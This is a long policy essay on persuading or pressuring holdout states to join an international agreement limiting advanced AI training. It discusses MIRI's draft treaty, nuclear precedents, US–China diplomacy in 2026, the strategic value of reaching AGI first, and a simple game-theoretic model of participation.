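# Coercing holdout states into an international AI agreement: incentives, leverage and limits

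## International AI agreements and the states that may refuse them

An international agreement on advanced AI would be a treaty in which governments accept common limits on what they and the companies in their territory may build. As of December 2026, no such treaty exists. Several groups have drafted one, mostly because they fear that humans could lose control of AI. Every draft faces the same difficulty, which is that the danger does not stay inside the country that creates it. If nineteen capable states stop and a twentieth carries on, the nineteen accept the limits but remain exposed to the danger. Many other treaties work even when some countries stay out. A trade pact still benefits its members, and each country that cuts its carbon emissions slows warming by some amount. The safety gained from a limit on AI depends largely on the capable state that restrains itself least.

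Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at human level across cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially smarter than humans at all of them. Inspectors cannot measure either directly, so most proposals instead regulate compute, the processing power used to train or run AI. The compute used in a training run is counted in FLOPs, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. A party is a state that has accepted an agreement and is legally bound by it, and parties acting together toward outsiders form a coalition. A holdout state refuses to join, or joins and later leaves, while the agreement continues to bind others.

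### The most detailed draft

The fullest text so far comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by its governance team (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that other states would join. The coalition would aim to delay superintelligence until somebody knows how to build it safely, which the team thinks could take decades. The team would also halt development before AGI, or at least before any AGI able to automate AI research, because such a system could lead to superintelligence very quickly.

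The draft centers on two compute thresholds. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs the coalition's approval and must let its monitors watch the run. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft also lists a ban on post-training (the additional training that turns a raw model into a usable one) above 10^23 FLOP.

These ceilings are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and by MIRI's count about thirty models had already passed 10^25 that year. The public could keep using existing systems, but new training would be limited to a scale well below the frontier. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. They chose a low limit because setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low. They also expect better algorithms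 to get more capability from the same compute each year, so the draft restricts some AI research as well.

A third limit would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site (the H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip used here as the unit of measure). That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025 and is roughly what a well-funded university lab owns. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated speed perform about 8 × 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so they would need around four years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only about two weeks to pass 10^22. The cap therefore makes the outright ban hard to evade on a small cluster, while the lower threshold depends much more on honest reporting.

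An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern this arrangement by unanimous consent, and a technical body would do the tracking and inspecting. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve any training run in the monitored band, whichever party's territory it took place in. Other articles cover chip sales, withdrawal, sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

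Scher and colleagues think restraint by the United States and China alone would not last long. If only the United States paused, they estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses from 2025, and the team adds that it is unclear how far the frontier then was from ASI. But the general conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures, because other developers would keep advancing while the leaders paused.

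The draft needs nearly every state to join. The team expects that a coalition including both powers could attract almost all other states through influence, offers of security and access to AI hardware for permitted uses, and sanctions where those fall short. The team presents this as a belief rather than a result, and it depends on both powers being very worried about ASI. The team also says that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

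### Consent, and the way around it

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies how treaties work, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without that state's consent. A holdout that trains a model at 10^26 FLOP would therefore not breach an AI treaty. The MIRI draft is consistent with this rule. MIRI explains that Article I requires parties only to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban on outsiders, not to enforce it themselves.

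The consent rule leaves the parties free to change their own conduct, which gives them most of their leverage. A state generally has no duty to provide other states with chips, loans or customers unless an earlier treaty, such as a trade agreement, requires it. Customary law is another possible route, since it can bind states that never signed a treaty. But custom develops from long and general practice, so it is poorly suited to a technology that changes every few months. A state that objects persistently from the start is also usually not bound by the custom.

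The main exception is a binding resolution of the United Nations Security Council. Every UN member has agreed, in Article 25 of the UN Charter, to carry out the Council's decisions, so such a resolution binds even states that would never have signed an equivalent treaty. The Council used this power unusually broadly in Resolution 1540 of April 2004, which ordered all states to refuse support to terrorists and other non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to pass and enforce domestic laws against such efforts. A similar resolution on AI could order every government to stop companies on its territory from training models above some threshold.

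The precedent is narrow, though. Pakistan, which had nuclear weapons and stood outside the main treaty against their spread, held an elected seat on the Council that year and voted in favour. It could do so because the resolution did not affect its own arsenal. An order to halt a government's own AI programme, or a company it regards as a national asset, would require a much larger concession.

Such an order would also need nine of the fifteen votes on the UN Security Council, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) could veto it. The veto rules out an order against the United States or China, the two states best placed to build AGI, or against any other state that a permanent member decides to protect. States may disobey even a unanimous Council. After North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, the Council unanimously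 demanded that the country abandon its nuclear weapons, but North Korea tested again in 2009.

### The nuclear precedent

MIRI modelled the opening article of its draft on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. Under the NPT, the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) keep their weapons and promise to negotiate toward disarmament. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. About 190 states have joined.

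India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India tested a device in 1974, and both India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998. Israel neither confirms nor denies having an arsenal, though almost every outside analyst thinks it has one. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested its first bomb less than four years later. Even France and China, which could have joined as recognised nuclear powers from the beginning, stayed out until 1992.

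The NPT, which people who propose AI treaties often cite, is fairly described as a success for nuclear weapons, but an AI treaty can't be judged by the same standard. In the 1960s many officials expected dozens of nuclear states, and today there are nine. The world has lived with the four arsenals beyond the five the treaty recognizes because deterrence still works against each of them and none gave its owner command over everyone else. If MIRI's researchers are right about ASI, a single holdout that builds it would defeat the whole purpose of the agreement, so a record of four failures in half a century, which is remarkably good for arms control, would be a disaster.

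India's reasons for refusing the NPT are also a warning for an AI agreement. Indian governments have long objected to the treaty as discriminatory because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons and denies them to the rest. The MIRI draft is more equal in one way, since the United States and China would have to stop too. But its governance is less equal than the NPT's, because two states hold the vetoes and their inspectors decide what may run in everyone else's data centres. A middle power could agree entirely about the danger and still object to this arrangement.

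### Free riders and racers

States stay out of agreements for two quite different reasons, and what works on one may do nothing to the other.

One reason a state may refuse to join is free riding. A free-riding state accepts that the danger is real and is glad that others have agreed to limits, but would prefer not to accept limits itself. For example, a mid-sized country with cheap electricity might decline to join so that foreign companies will move their training runs there. It has no plan to dominate anyone, and it does not want the agreement to collapse, because the agreement protects it too. Its stake is commercial and of ordinary size, so a coalition has a good chance of changing its mind by making staying out cost somewhat more than the extra business brings in.

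The other reason to refuse is the hope of winning the race to AGI. A racing state expects to gain power and money by finishing first or nearly first, and it thinks the risk of catastrophe is either exaggerated or worth taking. Each new signatory makes a free rider safer, but for a racer it removes a competitor, so a wider agreement can make refusal *more* tempting. Penalties that would persuade a free rider to sign may look small beside what a racer expects to gain, and the coalition may have to limit the racer's ability to build AGI rather than try to change its mind.

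Real governments will mix the two. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has explained taking part in the race by saying that it would happen even without him. A state can likewise race because it assumes that its rival will. From the outside it looks exactly like a state bent on winning, yet it might stop if it could be sure that the rival had stopped. It needs that assurance, and threats are useless or even harmful because they confirm what it already suspects about its rival.

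### Diplomacy in the autumn of 2026

Governments agreed to nothing in the last months of 2026 that limits how much compute anyone may use. The texts they did produce show who is willing to sign what.

On 21 September, as world leaders gathered at the UN in New York, Finland and Norway launched a short appeal, reproduced in full in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories ask companies for mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators, and governments for shared reporting of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds. Twenty-two leaders signed at launch, including the president of the European Commission and two leaders from Finland, so the list covers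 20 countries. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, gives the number as 22 countries, but seems to count each signature as a state. The leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed, but those of the United States and China did not. Aguirre reports that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI the day after the launch.

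A second text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), followed on 9 November. Nine governments signed it, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, none of which had been on the September list at launch. The United States and China again did not sign, but three of the leading American firms, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, did. The developers committed to building shutdown mechanisms for their models, including for use during training. A declaration is easier to sign than a treaty, and this one has no penalties.

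In September, alongside a round of trade consultations, US and Chinese negotiators held AI talks that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with its next meeting by November, and a channel for handling AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, not for ASI. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what sort of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

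Those details were supposed to come in November. The Chinese state-media commentary account 玉渊谭天 suggested an agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US-China AI dialogue will discuss"), covering a shared grading of AI risks and rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to report them. It also said more countries should have a voice.

It is uncertain whether the November round took place. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump's coming meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met there on 19 November. Five days later a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?") still described the next round as due that month.

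According to Bessent, Trump and Xi reached an understanding in Shenzhen that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The understanding also concerns the use of AI, so a state could honour it fully while racing to build ASI. In the same interview, Bessent said that American labs needed to keep their lead.

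The United States and China are at an early stage of the path MIRI proposes toward its agreement, and they have taken the steps slightly out of order. MIRI would have the two countries start by jointly renouncing AI attacks on critical infrastructure and tracking their own chips. They would then open secure channels between officials and notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits that each could verify. They have agreed on a channel, but the September and November outcomes do not include advance notice of training runs, and a cap is even further off. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

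## What a state expects to gain by reaching AGI first

Bessent assumed that the lead held by American labs is valuable when he said they must keep it. Its value is disputed, and how much a government would give up by signing an agreement depends on it. A state that accepts limits loses some growth if AGI turns out to be one more useful industry, but if AGI lets its first owner dominate everyone else, the state forgoes enormous power and may also leave it to a rival.

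### The argument for a decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all other states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the term familiar in 2014. Those who expect AGI to provide such a lead argue that AI systems would take over most of the work of improving AI. The country with the best systems would then improve them fastest, and a rival that worked just as hard with weaker systems would fall further behind. Eventually the leader would apply its systems to weapons, cyberattack and manufacturing, and no other state could keep up.

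If AI research is automated, the same lead in time could give a country a much larger advantage. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026) draws on earlier estimates that better software has been doubling what a given stock of chips can do about every six months. At that rate, a country six months ahead can do twice as much with the same chips. Automating the research might make software progress three to six times faster, which would cut the doubling time to one or two months. A six-month lead would then give an eightfold advantage if the doubling time were two months, and a 64-fold advantage if it were one.

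Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). In a passage collected in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he says that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, because months might separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, also describes an industrial scenario in which robots build more robots, growth reaches tens of percent a year, and the leader can produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

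All of that is still a forecast. The best evidence so far that a short lead brings strategic power comes from computer security. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. The company gave it to selected partners in April, and with its help Firefox fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure. The company has a commercial interest in governments seeing its products this way, and an advantage in finding bugs falls far short of world domination. Defenders can also use that advantage, as Firefox did.

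If two superpowers both accept the argument and race, the race can end in three ways. The state that is behind may conclude that waiting will weaken its position and attack the leader's AI programme, which is most likely if it can see or predict how fast the leader is progressing. If nobody attacks, the leader may get its decisive advantage. Or the AI may escape human control, in which case neither state wins. All of this assumes that AI becomes good enough to automate AI research. If progress stalls before then, access to the best model no longer decides the outcome, which becomes much harder to predict.

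### Nuclear weapons and the last step

In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that the last step works against a state with nuclear weapons. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States, yet the United States can't invade it without unacceptable losses and has had no noticeable success in making it give up its bombs. A nuclear state can destroy a city without first defeating an army, so being much richer or better armed is little help against it.

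To change this, AGI would have to make a first strike or a missile defence reliable enough for a state to risk its cities on it. The attacker would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher and succeed the first time, with no chance to rehearse. A threatened state could respond by smuggling small bombs into its rival's cities in advance. Fearon also points to limits that apply to any intelligence. For example, if a general privately tosses a coin to choose the direction of an attack, no machine can predict the choice before the order goes out.

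Fearon's reasoning depends on setting aside the possibility of an AGI that can do anything physics allows, because no policy makes sense against one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a threat may be hard to conceive of and still be likely. This is a fair point about superintelligence, but it gives a defence ministry very little to plan with, and governments have so far built their nuclear forces around dangers they can describe.

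The think tank LawAI argues that the winner of the race to AGI will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives, but that if AGI undermines deterrence, the world will become far more dangerous whoever wins.

Nuclear deterrence reduces what a state could gain by reaching AGI first, but doesn't eliminate it. Most states have no nuclear weapons, and the leader could still put pressure on them. Even against a nuclear state, the leader would have plenty of room to bargain hard over trade or regional influence, because Fearon's claim is mainly about conquest and vital interests. The argument does more to weaken the fear that drives racing, because if Fearon is right, the United States and China, as nuclear powers, don't need to win to survive.

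### How long a lead would last

A lead is also worth less if rivals can close it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that dominating other countries may require a large lead. If AI improves fairly smoothly, a country at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but have no decisive edge over one at level 29.

Rivals can stay close to the leader by distilling its model, which means training their own on its answers, or by stealing it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' security at about level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would hold off the best-resourced states. A state that is losing badly can also sabotage the leader's data centres.

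Small leads might still widen despite leaks because spying and imitation run at human speed, as a reader's comment on the copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the online forum LessWrong points out. If automated research made one country's progress a hundred times faster, ideas would not leak out a hundred times faster. This argument is strong for the slow spread of know-how but weaker for theft of the model itself, because a thief who copies the file gets all the accumulated progress at once. But the thief also needs enough chips to run the model, and the original owner will have made further progress by the time the stolen copy is working.

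Sytsma simulated a leader and a follower 4,000 times to find out when a head start lasts. The leader starts between three months and two years ahead in technology, deployment and hardware, and this head start then fades. Sytsma drew the other assumptions, including how quickly technology spreads and how much income goes back into hardware, at random from wide ranges.

The gap eventually closes in about a fifth of the runs, and the length of the head start makes little difference. In about half, the leader becomes at least a hundred times richer than the follower within twenty years, which requires growing roughly 26 percentage points faster every year. This result is more common with a longer head start. Where capital moves quickly, it occurs in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% with a two-year one.

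Self-improving AI was present in 96% of the hundredfold cases. The other 4% came almost entirely from leaders that kept spending extra income on more hardware. In this model, a few months' lead therefore matters a great deal if AI speeds up its own development, and usually much less if it doesn't. The percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, which deliberately allowed for very strong self-improvement, so they are not real-world probabilities. The model also leaves out any loss of control over AI.

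### How much money is at stake

Forecasts of the economic gain from AGI differ widely. In a growth model from RAND, an American policy research organisation, embracing AI agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster between 2025 and 2045. If that held every year for two decades, the economy would end up about twice as large as it would have been otherwise. This would be a huge gain, but it would not give the leader the power to dictate to other countries. RAND presents its figures as scenarios rather than predictions.

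Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers something much more extreme. In ordinary growth, an economy twice the size of another can grow at the same rate, so the ratio between them stays put. Once AGI and robots can do all the work, output can buy more workers, who produce more output. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, models this with a growth rate proportional to the size of the economy:

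Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the economy's starting size, k is a constant and t is time. Suppose one country's economy starts out twice as large as another's. Under the formula, the larger economy becomes infinite by the time the smaller one has doubled. No real economy would grow to infinity, but the example shows how a modest difference in size could become overwhelming. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

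A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to pull away from the rest, because otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter. Forethought thinks it could pass half, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise could take the American share to about 70%. This comparison has to measure each country's output relative to the rest of the world's, because multiplying a quarter share by eight would give more than 100%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

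The larger obstacle is that other countries would copy the technology. Forethought concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to prevent this, and is unsure whether any country would try. For example, American companies would want to sell AI services to German factories, and the robots those factories built would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made its own country richer. A state may therefore be unable to get both the full income from AI and lasting dominance, because the income comes from selling AI widely and dominance would require keeping much of it at home.

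Companies' spending gives a rough idea of what they expect to earn. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), a podcast recorded in June, the China scholar Kyle Chan cites estimates that spending on American data centres and computing will reach a trillion dollars or more in 2027. Investors can be wrong about revenue, but once they have spent the money they have a strong reason to oppose any treaty that leaves the data centres idle.

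### Who would collect it, and who would lobby

The companies that build AGI may keep little of its value, because AI has to work with factories, manual labour, expert knowledge and trusted brands. According to a newsletter essay from Forethought, the producers of general-purpose technologies have often captured only a small share of the gains. Competition between labs would push prices down further. Most factories and workers are outside the United States, so much of the benefit could end up abroad. But a company with no serious competitor could charge far more.

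Even a small share of the gains from AGI would give AI companies plenty to lobby for. The gains to users would be spread over millions of firms and households, many of them in other countries, while the losses from a cap on training would fall on a handful of labs, chipmakers and data-centre investors who know what they stand to lose. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, OpenAI has already told the American government that copyright restrictions would hurt the country in its race with China. Rendall and colleagues compare the industry's warnings about China to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in competition exaggerated foreign threats.

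Governments are badly placed to check such claims. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, compared with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Segal adds that the labs hold most of the knowledge about what new models can do. A US administration deciding whether to sign would have to get that information from the companies it proposed to restrain. Segal writes that China's Communist Party clearly controls the country's technology firms, even though their interests do not always match. A Chinese lab would therefore probably find it harder to block a treaty the leadership wanted.

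Lobbying would come from both supporters and opponents of a limit. R. David Edelman, a former White House technology official who spoke alongside Chan, said that AI is unpopular with most Americans and that anger is strongest near planned data centres. Those voters might welcome a limit. But he also said that pension funds are paying for part of the construction, which gives ordinary savers a stake in its continuing.

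### What Washington and Beijing think they are racing for

The US administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it imperative that the United States and its allies win. A congressional commission had already recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Yet the Action Plan also promotes exports of American AI, which makes more sense if the goal is market share than if it is a secret weapon. Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, finds three competing ideas of victory inside both governments: military superiority, economic supremacy, and a sphere of influence held together by access to AI.

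Beijing's stated priority is widespread adoption of AI. The State Council's AI+ Initiative, announced in August 2025, targets more than 70% uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Chan calls China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning its leaders take AI very seriously and want it in factories, hospitals and government offices, but don't treat AGI as the overriding goal. Some company founders have more ambitious goals than adoption. In September 2025, Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, named superintelligence as the company's ultimate aim.

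There is a respectable case that a state gains more from adopting AI widely than from reaching AGI first. Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that a higher benchmark score doesn't produce a drone, which takes minerals, a factory, trained engineers and power. Edelman says that China has more spare electricity than the United States and is adding capacity faster, and that some American companies privately admit to using Chinese models because they cost about 5% as much as American ones. Anthropic considers model intelligence the most important front in the competition, but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster.

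Anthropic's main reply is that the advantages of better models build on each other. More compute allows more experiments, which yield better algorithms, and better models help build their successors. If that loop becomes strong enough, it could also speed up the design of factories and robots, which would make today's manufacturing lead matter less. The disputes about adoption and short leads therefore both depend on how far AI can accelerate its own development, which is unknown.

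Scholars also disagree about what Beijing wants. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who argues that American-linked actors have almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance. Anthropic, by contrast, says the Chinese Communist Party is highly motivated to lead in AI and has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. Edelman takes a middle position, arguing that American politicians often use the race to justify policies they want anyway, but that a competitive drive is more deeply built in in China.

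Public statements can't settle whether China wants AGI, because China has been short of advanced chips the whole time it has been making them. A government that wanted AGI but lacked the compute might well promote AI adoption in the meantime, and it would look much like a government that had never wanted AGI. China's priorities could change if chips became plentiful, or if it came to believe that the United States was about to reach AGI first.

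If China mainly wants to adopt AI, it would give up less under an agreement like MIRI's draft than people usually assume, because it could keep adding existing models to its factories. The trillion-dollar American build-out depends much more on the large training runs that the draft forbids.

### Danger as a discount on the prize

Everything so far assumes that the winner can control the AGI it builds. A government that sees a one-in-ten chance of AGI escaping control should value winning less, because if that happens it gains nothing and may lose everything it already had. In another RAND model, the decision to race depends on the balance between the perceived benefit of being first and the perceived risk. Two governments with the same information about chips and models could therefore make opposite choices if one finds the danger more believable.

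The discount does not necessarily stop a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum halve the value of a race that both sides join, to reflect the danger, but in their illustration each state still does better by racing than by holding back alone. They add that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, and a government that took this view seriously could rank the outcomes differently. But officials may not take it seriously. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that leaders could accept a double-digit risk of losing control, much as people who said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War ranked defeat as worse than nuclear war.

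Fear of AI can make racing more attractive to a state that fears only its rival's AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in a passage quoted by Bauschard that Chinese projects will run alignment risks (the danger of AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) that American companies are carefully preventing. Someone who believes this sees far more danger in a Chinese victory than in an American one, and so has another reason to want the United States to win. Bauschard objects that if AI becomes powerful enough to make every other source of national strength irrelevant, nobody should assume that the United States will still control it.

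Experts disagree enough that a leader can find support for almost any discount. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% thought that power-seeking AI was at least as likely as not to emerge by 2043. That figure is alarming, but most of the researchers put the odds below even.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that whoever comes first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. President Trump has voiced that expectation plainly. Rendall and colleagues quote his line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and cite a September 2026 New York Times report in which he said that reining in AI takes only a smart president. According to Amodei, Bessent sees grave danger in a Chinese lead. The leaders who signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, also in September 2026, were more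 worried about the technology itself.

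## How a state decides whether to join

A government that wants the rewards of winning the AI race and worries about the danger still has to compare racing with what an agreement offers. A single inequality can express that comparison. It is crude, and no foreign ministry will fill in the numbers, but it shows what each kind of pressure would have to achieve and roughly how hard that would be.

### The participation condition

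Let a kept agreement, meaning one that every party honours, be worth 1 to the state, and let a catastrophe such as losing control of AI be worth 0. If the state stays out and races, the race ends in catastrophe with probability d. If it doesn't, the state wins with probability p and gets W, or loses and gets L. It does better by joining when

(1 − d)[pW + (1 − p)L] < 1

This is the participation condition. The left side is the state's expected payoff from staying out. W is above 1 for any state that would rather win than live under the agreement. L depends on how the state expects a victorious rival to behave, and is close to 0 for a government that thinks defeat would destroy it.

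A coalition can change the left side by imposing a penalty, S, or by stopping the project through sabotage or force. If it succeeds in stopping the project, with probability q, the state keeps only B. Staying out is then worth

(1 − q)(1 − d)[pW + (1 − p)L] + qB − S

and the state joins if this comes to less than 1.

In this example, the numbers are only illustrative. An ambitious state gives itself an 80% chance of winning (p = 0.8) and sees a 20% chance of catastrophe (d = 0.2). It values winning three times as much as the agreement (W = 3) and places no value on losing (L = 0). Before anyone applies pressure, staying out is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 3 = 1.92 times as much as the agreement. The table shows how much each term would have to change, on its own, for the state to join.

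| What changes | At the start | Needed for the state to join | Where it comes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for staying out (S) | 0 | above 0.92 | Economic sanctions and trade penalties |
| Chance of winning (p) | 0.8 | below 0.42 | Denying chips, chipmaking equipment and AI models |
| Chance that others stop the project (q), with B = 0.5 | 0 | above 0.65 | Sabotage and military force |
| Chance of catastrophe, as the state sees it (d) | 0.2 | above 0.58 | What a state expects to gain by reaching AGI first |
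| Value of the agreement | 1 | above 1.92 | Rewards for joining and terms of exit |

Verification, which has its own section, affects a state's decision by changing the other terms. A state can't sabotage a project it hasn't found, and it gets the agreement's full value of 1 only if it can check whether its rivals are complying.

These are very large changes. A penalty of 0.92 is nearly the whole difference in value between a kept agreement and catastrophe, and it is hard to imagine a trade embargo doing that much harm. The formula also overstates the effect of sanctions because it applies S in every outcome, whereas a state that won a decisive strategic advantage could demand that the coalition lift them. Moderate measures can still be enough in combination. If chip controls cut p to 0.6, the chance of being stopped is 0.3, and the penalty is 0.2, then staying out is worth about 0.96 and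 the state joins, though none of these measures would be enough alone.

The numbers in this example also make the state hard to persuade. A state with W = 3 values the gain from winning, which is 2, at twice what it would lose in a catastrophe, which is 1. Many governments would do the reverse. And if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, as Fearon expects, winning brings less and losing does less harm. With W = 1.3 and L = 0.8, and the same p and d as before, staying out is worth 0.96, so the state would sign without any pressure.

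### Why the last holdout has the most to gain

A state's chance of winning depends on who else is still racing. Suppose two equal rivals each have W = 2, d = 0.2 and L = 0. While both race, each has p = 0.5, so racing is worth 0.8 and both would prefer a kept agreement. If one of them signs and halts, the other's chance of winning rises to, say, 0.95. Staying out is then worth 1.52 to the other state, which gives it a reason to refuse the agreement it preferred when both were racing.

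With more than two capable states, p rises with each signature, so the last state left to sign is the most tempted to stay out. Drafters can reduce this temptation by having the limits take effect only when all the capable states have signed, so that no state halts while a rival is still deciding. But the slowest state then delays the limits for everyone.

A state that races alone may also face less danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race in which each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI, which turns out well with a probability equal to that team's safety level. A good AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity.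 At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, the chance of disaster with n teams is

1 − μ/(en)

or zero if μ is at least en. With μ = 1 and full enmity, that works out at 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity between two teams brings it down to zero. The surprising result is about information. If two fully hostile teams can see each other's capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts corners to stay in front. This is awkward for verification, and a reason for inspectors to report whether a country is complying without revealing how far it has got.

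In the version where everyone's capability is visible, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If a holdout's rivals stopped, its lead would grow, and it could slow down a little and take more care. If that lowered d from 0.2 to 0.1 in the example above, staying out would be worth 1.71 instead of 1.52. But Armstrong and colleagues assume that a careful enough team faces no risk. If MIRI's researchers are right that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, d stays high despite the extra care.

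Environmental treaties have a milder version of the problem. No third party can enforce a treaty between states, so its members must find it in their own interest to keep it. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models such treaties in two ways. In the first model, the number of signatories, the terms and the behaviour of outsiders all depend on one another. In the second, countries play the same game indefinitely and can use only punishments that they would not later prefer to renegotiate. In both models, a treaty does little better than no treaty when many countries share a resource.

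The holdout in this case only free-rides. Barrett points out that once the others cooperate, each country would earn even more by leaving the work to them. A country that keeps burning coal saves the cost of stopping and still gets most of the benefit of a cooler climate. But it gains no power over the others, so ordinary penalties might be enough, which is the idea behind the climate club proposed by the economist William Nordhaus. An AI holdout, by contrast, gets its best chance at W because the others have stopped.

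One difference makes an AI agreement easier to reach. Barrett's pessimism is about resources that many countries share, whereas only a few states could reach AGI first. It is easier to bargain with a handful of governments than with 190, even if each has far more to gain by refusing.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who think an AI agreement is hopeless often call the race a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by defecting no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. The two equal rivals above are in this position. A more hopeful comparison is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together but only a rabbit each if they hunt alone. Each prefers to cooperate if the other does, and defects only out of fear that the other will.

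Whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on the value of racing against a rival that has already halted. If that value is above 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and proof that the rival has stopped makes matters worse. If it is below 1, the game is a stag hunt, and the same proof gives a nervous government the reassurance it needs. With W = 2 and p = 0.95, the value falls below 1 once d exceeds about 0.47. At d = 0.5, racing alone is worth 0.95, so a state that trusts its rival to keep the agreement will keep it too.

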